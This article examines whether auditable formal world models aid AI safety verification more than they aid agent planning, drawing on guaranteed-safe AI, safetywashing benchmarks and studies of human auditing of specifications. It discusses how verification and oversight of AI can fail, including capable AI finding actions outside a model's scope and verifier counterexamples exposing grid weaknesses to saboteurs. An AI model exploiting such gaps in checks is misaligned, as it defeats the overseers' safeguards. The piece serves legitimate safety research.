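# Auditable Formal World Models and Learned Neural Simulators: Which Helps Safety More Than It Helps Agents Plan?

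## Background: two kinds of world model and what they are for

A world model describes what is likely to happen when a person, robot or program takes a certain action in a certain situation. Epidemiologists use one to compare vaccination plans, and aircraft engineers use one to test a controller before anyone flies with it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually means a model that a computer can run, so that people or programs can see the predicted consequences of an action without carrying it out.

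An auditable formal world model is written in a formal language, in which every statement has an exact meaning, so that other people can read its assumptions and dispute them. A learned neural simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what comes next. Its assumptions are spread across many numerical weights, so nobody can simply read them.

### States, actions and probabilities

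Most definitions of a world model share one mathematical form. Given the current state of the world and an agent's action, the model returns a probability for each state that might follow. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026), a paper on simulating phone interfaces, writes this as p: S × A → Δ(S), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Δ(S) the set of probability distributions over states.

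*Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses a gas grill as an example. In a world model of the grill, the state records whether the gas bottle is connected, where the knob is set (from 0 for off to 3 for high), how big the flame is and whether there is meat on the grill. Suppose the bottle is connected, the knob is at high and there is no flame yet. The cook presses the igniter, which sparks nine times in ten (an invented figure). For this state and action, the model returns a high flame with probability 0.9 and no flame with probability 0.1.

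The cook may not see the whole state, for instance if the bottle is in a closed cupboard. Many definitions therefore include a second distribution for what the agent observes in each state, and often a third for the reward it receives. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists all three, and adds that researchers often call work a "world model" when it fits the formulas but doesn't serve the purpose.

The modeller may also not know how reliable the igniter is. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) handle this by letting the model return a set of distributions instead of a single one. For example, the set could contain one distribution for every igniter failure rate between 10% and 50%. Any safety check then has to succeed for every distribution in the set. They suggest the same approach for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both readably and accurately.

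### Probabilistic programs and causal models

A probabilistic program is one way to write a world model down. van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a definition that starts from ordinary code and adds two abilities: the program can draw values at random from a distribution, and it can condition on an observation, which means keeping only what is compatible with something seen. With the knob at high and one press of the igniter, the grill looks like this in simplified notation:

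```
connected = sample(Bernoulli(0.95))   # is the gas bottle connected?
spark     = sample(Bernoulli(0.90))   # does the igniter spark?
gas_level = connected * 3             # the knob is at 3, high
flame     = gas_level * spark
observe(flame == 0)                   # the cook sees no flame
return connected
```

`Bernoulli(0.95)` is a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Without the `observe` line, the program is a plain simulator, and about 855 runs in 1,000 end with a flame (0.95 × 0.90). With that line, the program calculates how likely each possible cause is, given what the cook saw. Either no bottle was connected (probability 0.05), or one was connected and the igniter failed (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095). The chance of a missing bottle rises from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. A second press without a flame raises it to about 84%.

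That last figure depends on the assumption that the two presses are independent, but a flat battery would make both fail. The model is "auditable" in the sense that someone who knows grills can find the line that makes this assumption, object to it and add a variable for the battery.

Giving a probabilistic program an exact meaning still takes care. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that the major languages, Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC, usually condition on continuous quantities, such as a temperature, in a way that can leave a program ill-defined or produce results that conflict with statistical theory.

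Causal models put the emphasis elsewhere, on what depends on what. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the grill with seven variables and three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A graph can represent the same model, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level but not how.

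The model is causal because of how it handles interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, so the meat comes out well done (3). Now somebody forces the flame to low, perhaps by lighting a little kerosene instead. To work out the result, one replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare (1), while the gas level stays at 3, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows.

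Observing a low flame, by contrast, would be a reason to think that the gas is low. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who sees house lights on and infers that someone is home, but would not infer this from having switched them on. This distinction matters for world models because an agent's actions are interventions.

The two notations overlap a good deal. Causal models can include probabilities, and each line of the grill program can also be read as a causal equation, with an intervention overwriting the line.

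### Learned neural simulators

To build a learned simulator of the grill, engineers would collect many hours of barbecue video, at least some of it with a log of the cook's actions. During training, the network predicts what follows from the frames so far and the cook's next action, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The finished network might reproduce failing igniters at roughly the right rate, but the number 0.90 would not be written anywhere in it.

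*World Models* (2026), a survey, separates learned simulators that predict pixels or sensor readings from those that predict compressed internal states, which usually take less computation and are more useful for planning. It also warns that deterministic models, which give a single answer, may blend possible outcomes when the future is uncertain. For the grill, a deterministic model could predict a faint flame between lit and unlit, while a stochastic model would sample one outcome or the other.

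Genie 4 is a current example of a simulator that produces images. It was announced on 27 October 2026, as reported in gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, it turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore and change in real time.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a system for the video game Minecraft that predicts compressed video frames. One network, the tokenizer, compresses each frame into a small set of numbers. Another, the dynamics model, receives those numbers together with the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In training, the researchers add noise to the compressed frames, and the dynamics model learns to restore the clean ones. At run time, it starts from pure noise and produces the next frame in four steps. Most of the training video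 can lack a record of the player's actions, because the model can learn the effects of those actions from a small amount of video that includes one.

World models can also be written in ordinary program code, usually by a language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish these code world models, where the language model only writes the code, from language models that predict the next state themselves. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives an example in a small grid world. The language model receives examples of real events that its earlier code ruled out, and has to write a better function that takes a state and an action and returns a sample of the next state.

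### Planners and policies

An agent can use a world model at the moment of choice or beforehand, in practice.

To choose an action, an agent needs a planner, a procedure that searches the model for actions that reach a goal. If the goal is medium meat, a planner for the grill tries the knob settings in the model, finds that the high setting gives well-done meat and the medium setting gives medium, and picks the medium setting. Van de Meent and colleagues describe the same process in a board game, where a player simulates a move, then the opponent's likely reply, and so on until reaching a position whose value is known. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give almost ten million sequences, so practical planners examine only a fraction of them.

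A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. "If there is no flame, press again; after three failures, turn the knob off" is a policy, and following it requires no search. A world model can still help produce a policy. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues first trained the simulator, then trained a policy to imitate recorded players, and then improved the policy on sequences the simulator generated, using a learned estimate of reward as the score. The policy never interacted with the real game during training. This approach is attractive for robots because a half-trained robot practising in the physical world is often unsafe.

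Both kinds of world model can serve both purposes. A planner can search a learned simulator, and the grill program could generate practice runs for a policy.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

People could also use world models to check whether an agent is safe before letting it act. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of methods for this called guaranteed-safe AI. Each method combines a world model with a specification, which formally states what outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

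The specification needs the world model because safety mostly concerns outcomes. An engineer needs only a robot cook's inputs and outputs to confirm that it sends the "off" signal after three failed attempts to light the grill. But whether gas then collects under the lid depends on the grill, which the world model has to describe.

In the formal version, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if it falls in a permitted range. Suppose the robot cook follows the three-press policy above, and the specification requires that the chance of leaving unlit gas flowing be under 1 in 5,000 per attempt. In the model, the presses fail independently, the igniter fails between one time in ten and one time in two, and the knob sticks open one time in 1,000. In the worst case, the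 igniter fails half the time, so the chance of three failures followed by a stuck knob is ½ × ½ × ½ × 1/1,000, or 1 in 8,000. This is below the limit, so the policy passes. The guarantee does not cover gas from a cracked hose, because the model does not include a hose.

For a system of any substantial size, the sum would be too long to write out in a paragraph, so the verifier would instead produce a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that a small trusted program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, including estimates that approach a correct bound as computing time increases. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining the world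 model on a six-level scale by how much safety each would provide.

They want this world model to be separate from the AI under examination, mainly so that nobody has to understand the AI. If the verifier can show that the AI's behaviour or output meets the specification, the guarantee holds no matter how opaque the AI is or how its developers trained it. They also expect the world to be easier to write down than skill at acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. The alternative would be to extract a readable policy from the neural network and prove things about that directly. They acknowledge that it is an empirical question which approach is easier in a given field.

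A separate model also lets regulators and other outsiders challenge its assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, David Dalrymple (2024) argues that because a proof relies on the model being true of the environment, teams of people must audit the model, and it must be written in a language that they can understand and that formal methods can handle.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is putting £59m into work of this kind, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann describes the current aim as an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified models, code and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

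### Dual use

"Dual-use" commonly describes technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, which is how ARIA uses it in the phrase "high-risk dual-use AI". In the debate about world models, it instead means safety work that also makes AI more capable. In the grill example, a verifier uses the model to bound the chance of a gas leak, but a planner could search the same model for the best way to cook a steak. The model may not help both equally. Do world models that people can read and check help make AI safe more than they help AI agents plan?

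## The dual-use test: the claim and its premises

People who answer yes do not have to show that formal world models are useless for planning. They have to show that these models help safety a good deal, and that they help planners less than learned simulators do. The argument has four premises:

1. People can check a formal world model well enough to find its important mistakes.
2. Once people have checked the model, a safety proof based on it is worth more than evidence from a learned simulator.
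3. A formal model helps an agent plan less than a learned simulator built with the same effort.
4. The difference survives when highly capable AI uses the model.

If people cannot check the model, an error-free proof can still rest on a model of a grill that omits the gas hose. On a scale from 0 to 5, Dalrymple and colleagues put a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. Without the audit, there is much less reason to rank the formal model higher.

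People might also manage the checking but gain little from it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a safety proof covering n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Testing alone might well justify more than 37% confidence, and then the proof would add nothing.

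If a formal model helps planning as much as a simulator does, it may still be worth building for its safety benefit, but there is no dual-use reason to prefer it. The third premise is most plausible where a conservative model is enough for a proof. A wide range of igniter failure rates was enough to bound the risk of a gas leak, but the actual rate would be more useful for planning when to take the steak out of the fridge.

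The fourth premise matters because the worst dangers that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to prevent come from systems more capable than today's. Greater capability could shift the result toward either safety or planning. A stronger AI can find proofs faster, and in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early statement of Dalrymple's plan, this help can affect only the efficiency of checking, not its correctness. It can also search the world model more deeply for ways to reach its goals, or find actions that the model's writers never considered. In the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a longer explanation of the plan, one person asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw. Another replied that rejecting any action that might exploit one would be enough, but considered it a wide-open question how much useful work an AI could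 do under that rule.

### Where the test comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed judging technologies in this comparative way. He argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them.

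Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. They say it requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach. *Beyond Defensive Technology* attributes a variant called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

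In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, describes three ways to reduce a technology's risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive one limits its harm without changing it, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. A formal world model could be a safety technology if a verifier uses it to constrain an agent, or a substitute if developers use it in place of a learned simulator. Sandberg expects the approach to work best where a technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. By that standard, a model of one power grid is easier to judge than a general-purpose modelling language.

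Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the comparison to individual research projects. If a new method improves a model's score on a safety test while its general abilities stay the same, the method has clearly helped. If those abilities rise too, the effect on overall risk is uncertain, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such a rise a "capabilities externality" and ask researchers to measure it alongside the safety gain. Their list of capability advances that also happen to help safety includes better world models, which complicates the claim about formal models. An agent with a better world model achieves more and may cause fewer unintended effects. However, they mean the agent's own world model, not a separate one for the verifier.

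In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far existing safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low, and noted for comparison that scores on two American school maths tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%.

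| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
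| GCG | It resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

A developer could raise the scores in the first four rows by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they found that it was possible with around half of the benchmarks.

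The choice of measure can decide the result even when the property stays the same. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is visible in the formula. If a(c) is the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence c, then

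Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c)).

The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate, whether or not its confidence is well calibrated. Comparisons of world models could have the same problem, because a score for predictive accuracy rewards something useful to both planners and verifiers. Counting how often something happens that the model rules out would be more informative, because such errors undermine a proof.

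Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety research is separate from capability research, which is a reason not to accept the four premises just because they sound sensible. But their study does not test the premises either. It left out transparency, the safety topic closest to auditing, and its correlations across different models do not show what happens when someone adds a safety method to one model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, offers some evidence about the effect of adding a safety method. Fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict.

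### Measuring benefit and uplift

For world models, the safety side of the comparison is the verification benefit, B₀ − B₁, where B₀ is the lowest upper bound on the probability of harm that people can justify without the formal model, and B₁ is the lowest they can justify with it.

The robot cook shows how this works, again with invented figures. Engineers have watched it try to light real grills 3,000 times without leaving unlit gas flowing. By a standard statistical rule, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of this failure is below about 3 in 3,000, or 10 in 10,000. The formal model gives a bound of 1 in 8,000, or 1.25 in 10,000, but the engineers must add the risk of everything the model leaves out, such as the cracked hose. If they can justify a figure of 1 in 10,000 for that risk, the new bound is 2.25 in 10,000 and the benefit is 7.75 in 10,000. If the best figure they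 can justify is 10 in 10,000, the new bound is 11.25 in 10,000, which is no improvement on the bound from testing, so the benefit is zero.

A small difference can still be valuable. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to count "nines of reliability", where 99% safe is two nines and 99.9% is three. Going from three nines to four lowers the probability of failure by only 0.09 percentage points, but it makes failure ten times rarer. They argue that for a disaster that can happen only once, each extra nine is worth about as much as the last.

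The planning side of the test is the uplift, which is the average return an agent gets with the formal model minus the average return the same agent gets with its best alternative. The agent must be the same in both cases, because otherwise the uplift could include the effect of a better planner. Suppose the robot cooks 60 steaks in 100 as ordered with no world model, 88 with a learned simulator and 90 with the formal model. The uplift is 30 steaks per 100 compared with no model, but only 2 compared with the simulator, which is the right comparison if the robot could have had one.

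Research on misuse has the same difficulty with baselines. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as what a determined user gains from an AI model over documents, search engines and software that are already available, and criticizes AI companies for measuring it in ways that cannot be compared. In the debate about world models, both the safety benefit and the planning benefit need a fair baseline. Comparing a formal model with no evidence at all on safety, and with an excellent simulator on planning, predetermines the conclusion that it helps safety more. The baselines also change as learned simulators improve, which lowers the planning uplift of every existing formal model. The verification benefit may fall as well, if better simulators make for better tests.

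The ratio of the safety gain to the planning gain is a bad guide when both are small. Suppose one model lowers the bound on harm by 0.02 percentage points and raises the planning score by 0.01 points, while another lowers the bound by 20 percentage points and raises the score by 20 points. The first has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, yet the first hardly changes anything. If the experiment can measure planning scores only to within 0.05 points, the first model's ratio could also come out very large or negative by chance. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but their practical advice is to measure safety and capabilities separately.

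A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that a model does more good than harm, because the two numbers have different units. To convert them to the same unit, we would need to know how much a given piece of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, reports that nobody has measured that.

### Objections to the test

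Bostrom's exception for responsible countries already implies one objection, which is that it matters who gets the model. An accurate formal model of a chemical plant helps the plant's owner, the safety inspector and a saboteur in different ways, and a single uplift figure does not show these differences. When a reader asked whether outsiders could train their own agents in the formal models, Gabin Kolly, who co-wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, replied that the models probably should not be public, though openness might be acceptable if training an agent in them were too expensive for anyone else. He added that secrecy would make it harder to invite researchers from many countries.

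The test can account for this if people calculate the uplift separately for each group that could obtain the model. However, restricting access also reduces the safety benefit, because the first premise depends on people finding mistakes, and fewer people will find them in a secret model.

Another objection is that the test measures benefit at one moment, while much of the benefit of safety work comes later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats safety knowledge as something that goes on protecting later systems. Suppose the monthly hazard of catastrophe is 1% and some research cuts it by a tenth. The research lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points in the first month and by about 3.4 over five years. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that checking each new AI system should take much less work once good specifications and verification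 methods exist.

But improvements in planning also last, and they can shorten the time available for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety work before more capable ones replace them. A fair test would therefore track both effects over the same period, which is hard to do in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. Formal proofs are only a partial exception, because it is still hard to measure whether the world model matches the world.

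Some people reject the comparison because they think useful safety work always raises capability. One argument that Ren and colleagues collect is that self-driving cars are not widely used because they are not robust enough, so making them robust makes them more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the view that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that many neglected problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can let others make the advances and use the results. The correlations in *Safetywashing* also count against the claim that safety work always raises capability, since calibration error and resistance to attacks do not reliably improve with general ability.

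The objection is stronger against formal world models than against calibration. If a proof shows that an agent is safe to run a factory, the owner will probably let it, and the agent will then do more in the world even though its planning has not improved. Planning uplift as defined here does not count this. Letting the agent run the factory may be right if the proof is sound, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier.

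### Three cases

The rules of chess are about as easy to audit as a world model can be, and they allow proofs. A program that knows the rules can check every reply in a simple endgame and prove that White wins, which no number of recorded games could do. But the third premise fails for chess. A simulator trained on those games could at best reproduce the rules, so a planner can hardly do worse with the rules than with the simulator. The fourth premise looks doubtful too. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering nearly two billion sequences. The rules therefore help a strong planner a great deal but a weak one only a little. All this assumes an agent that lacks the rules. Everyone already has them, so publishing them again would bring no benefit and no uplift.

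A weather model gives nearly the opposite result. A ship's captain cannot change the weather, so the model matters only as part of a larger model that includes the ship. Physicists can read the equations for moving air, but small errors in today's measurements grow quickly, and a formal model of next week that accounted for them would have to allow a very wide range of storms. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee should weaken as the model becomes less certain. Here it might be little better than the historical frequency of storms on the route. That range would also be of little use for choosing a route, and a captain would prefer a learned simulator if it forecast more accurately. Benefit and uplift would both be small, and their ratio could be almost anything.

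Dalrymple and colleagues single out power grids as one use. A town might draw between 60 and 90 megawatts over two lines that can each carry 100. If either line fails, the other can carry the whole load, and a verifier can prove this for every level of demand in that range. Records of normal operation would be weak evidence for the same conclusion, because lines rarely fail when demand is at its highest. The verification benefit is therefore large. The planning uplift for the grid's operator is probably small, since the operator already has a model of the grid for its daily work.

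If demand rises to 120 megawatts, the proof fails, and the verifier can return a counterexample in which one line is down and the other is overloaded. This gives an engineer a reason to build a third line, but it also gives a plan of attack to a saboteur who previously had no model of the grid.

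## What it takes for people to audit a world model

The case for formal world models depends on people being able to find the important mistakes in them. In experiments, people often misjudge the formal statements they read, and nobody could read the longest models in full. The premise therefore seems less safe than it does when the example is a six-line program about a grill.

### Readable, auditable, accurate and complete

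A world model is readable if a person can follow its text. It is auditable if a person can find its assumptions and dispute them, accurate if it predicts well, and complete if it covers what matters for the decision at hand. A model can have any of the first three properties without the next.

A world model can be readable and still be, for practical purposes, impossible for people to audit. Suppose an engineer picks twenty yes-or-no facts about the grill, such as whether it is windy and whether the lid is closed, and writes an English sentence for every combination of them, giving the chance that the grill lights. Anyone can follow a single sentence, but there are 2²⁰ of them, just over a million, and none states the assumption that wind makes no difference when the lid is closed. To discover that assumption, a reader would have to compare about 262,000 pairs of sentences.

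The grill program is much easier to audit, because anyone can point to the line that makes the igniter work nine times in ten. But the program can still be inaccurate. In a damp garden, the igniter might work only six times in ten, and the program would predict a flame too often until somebody measured the igniter and changed the number.

With the number corrected, the program predicts flames well, but it has no variable for carbon monoxide, so it is incomplete for someone who wants to light the grill in a closed garage. Comparing its predictions with what happens would not reveal this omission, because none of them are about carbon monoxide.

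A world model can be accurate without being precise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by a co-author of the original proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. If the temperature does stay below 50, the model is accurate, even though it gives little information about the exact figure. The essay also uses "complete" in its usual formal-methods sense, meaning that every truth about the system follows from the model. A safety audit can use a weaker standard, that the model includes every way the harm in question could happen.

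A learned simulator can be accurate without being readable or auditable. The value of that accuracy depends on what people use the simulator for. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about the plans, behaviour and real operations that depend on it, and warns that a good result at one of these levels does not guarantee a good result at another.

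### Three diagrams for the same data

Causal diagrams are among the most readable world models, but a clear diagram can be wrong in a way that no amount of observational data will reveal. Suppose engineers record every day whether a machine runs hot, whether its oil is thin and whether it shakes. The oil is thin on 20% of days. The machine runs hot on 80% of those days and shakes on 70% of them. On the other days, it runs hot 10% of the time and shakes 5% of the time. Within each group of days, the machine is just as likely to shake when it runs hot as when it doesn't.

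Heat might thin the oil, which then lets the machine shake. Or shaking might break down the oil, which then lets the machine heat up. Or the oil might thin with age and cause both. Writing h for heat, o for thin oil and s for shaking, the three diagrams break up the probability of any combination differently:

- heat → thin oil → shaking: P(h) × P(o given h) × P(s given o)
- shaking → thin oil → heat: P(s) × P(o given s) × P(h given o)
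- heat ← thin oil → shaking: P(o) × P(h given o) × P(s given o)

With these records, all three products come to the same number for every combination, so the data fit all three diagrams equally well. The diagrams disagree only about interventions. The machine shakes on 18% of days at present. If engineers install a cooler that keeps it from ever running hot, the predictions are:

| Diagram | Days with shaking after cooling |
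|---|---|
| heat → thin oil → shaking | 8.4% |
| shaking → thin oil → heat | 18% |
| heat ← thin oil → shaking | 18% |

If the specification allows shaking on at most 10% of days, a policy of constant cooling passes with the first diagram and fails with the other two. Neither a verifier nor an auditor who only compares the diagrams with the records can determine which diagram is right. Finding out requires an experiment, such as cooling the machine on randomly chosen days, or an engineer who knows from other evidence how this oil behaves. The audit therefore needs people who know the subject as well as people who can read the notation.

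### The six-level scale

The scale on which Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models makes this kind of expert audit the defining feature of level 3.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the AI's training |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough probability to models from the scientific literature |
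| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds |

Guaranteed-safe AI by definition includes quantitative safety guarantees. These are impossible at level 0, where a verifier has nothing to check the AI's effects against, but possible at level 5, because the specification does not depend on what the world is like. At the levels in between, a verifier can calculate a bound relative to the model, but people still have to decide how far to trust the model. The definition does not require the model to be readable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann says that world models should "ideally" be auditable, because otherwise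 people cannot be as confident about what is in them. In the online discussion of the paper, one of its defenders similarly concedes that at level 1, people could train a black-box model to predict every variable in their definition of harm and easily see whether it predicts harm, but might not trust it very much.

The ranking orders the levels by how much safety each would provide if achieved. Ammann explains that feasibility is a separate question, and the robot cook shows why the two orders can differ. A proof that it sends the "off" signal after three failed attempts would be at level 5 because it concerns only the program, and an engineer could probably produce one today. A proof that no gas collects under the lid cannot be at level 5, because in some possible worlds the valve does not respond to the signal. A level 4 model of the valve would have to be derived from physics, which is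 much harder than the level 5 proof about the program. For most questions about harm in the physical world, level 3 may be the highest level anyone can reach soon, and that level depends on what people can find when they audit.

### Experiments on judging formal statements

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when, such as "between steps 5 and 10, always stay out of this area". Participants first learned the rules and the notation and practiced with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, shown as formulas, indented English or decision trees. For each one, they decided whether every plan that satisfied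 it would win and, if not, whether this was because no plan could satisfy it or because some plan that satisfied it would lose.

On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected about 50%.

Participants tended to make the more dangerous mistake of approving flawed specifications. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering all the plans that the specification allowed. An auditor of a world model could likewise stop after thinking of one situation that the model handles correctly.

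Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar had widely varying scores and were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred English translations of the specifications to the formulas, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

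Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% directly to people who check real robots, because their participants were new to the task, earned only 67 cents for each correct answer, and had little to lose by being wrong. Even the experts may rarely check specifications by hand in their normal work. But the study casts doubt on a claim that researchers often make without testing. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable by humans, and none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

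The earlier experiments they summarise had mixed results. In a course on formal specification, Bollin and a colleague found that students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists with training in Z, a specification language. When the formal statements referred to real things, the participants tended to fall back on everyday reasoning about those things. This is worrying for world models, which always refer to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

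More recent research looks at formal statements written by AI. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gave participants a plain-language description of a function and machine-written assertions, which are statements that should be true when the program runs. It found that participants judged the assertions poorly and were too confident in their judgments. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications from several sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings for specifications written by the paper's AI system, also called SpecSyn, did not differ significantly from ratings for the reference versions. The study presents this as a sign of quality, which it may be, but the ratings record the students' impressions, and people in the capture-the-flag study also had a favourable impression of a format that did not help them.

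*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. One of its authors reviewed 300 formal problem statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The reviewer compared each part of a statement with its description in ordinary language, following a fixed list of questions and using no AI. To record an error, the reviewer had to produce a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file. The project confirmed errors in 22 of the 300 problems (7.3%). The review found 21 of them, and the other was found only when somebody tried to prove the corresponding theorem. The share of all errors that the review caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many both methods missed. Still, the result suggests that an experienced person with a good procedure can find many mistakes. Requiring a test case may also have helped, because it made the reviewer look for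 ways a statement could fail.

All these studies concern specifications or other statements about programs. Auditing a world model requires a similar skill, because the reader has to work out everything that a text allows. It also adds a difficulty that the experiments avoided, because an auditor of a grid model has to compare it with a grid that nobody knows completely. For a capture-the-flag specification, by contrast, the correct answer follows from the rules of the game.

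### When AI writes faster than people read

A careful reviewer can check 300 short statements, but AI can produce far more. According to ARIA's May 2026 thesis, AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of programmers once wrote in several months. It cites a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour (an invented but reasonable figure), reading all 16,000 takes two full working weeks, and the AI could have replaced the code several times by then.

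The number of things to check can grow faster than the model's text. The assumption that two presses of the igniter fail independently is about a pair of events, and a model with 1,000 uncertain events has 499,500 pairs. A shared cause, like a flat battery, could link any of them. Mistakes also add up. If the error rate in *AuXSpec* held, a model with 1,000 separate statements would contain about 73 faulty ones, and a team that missed only one in 22 of those would still leave about three. Those three might be harmless, but a single mistake in a statement that a safety proof relies on can make the proof worthless.

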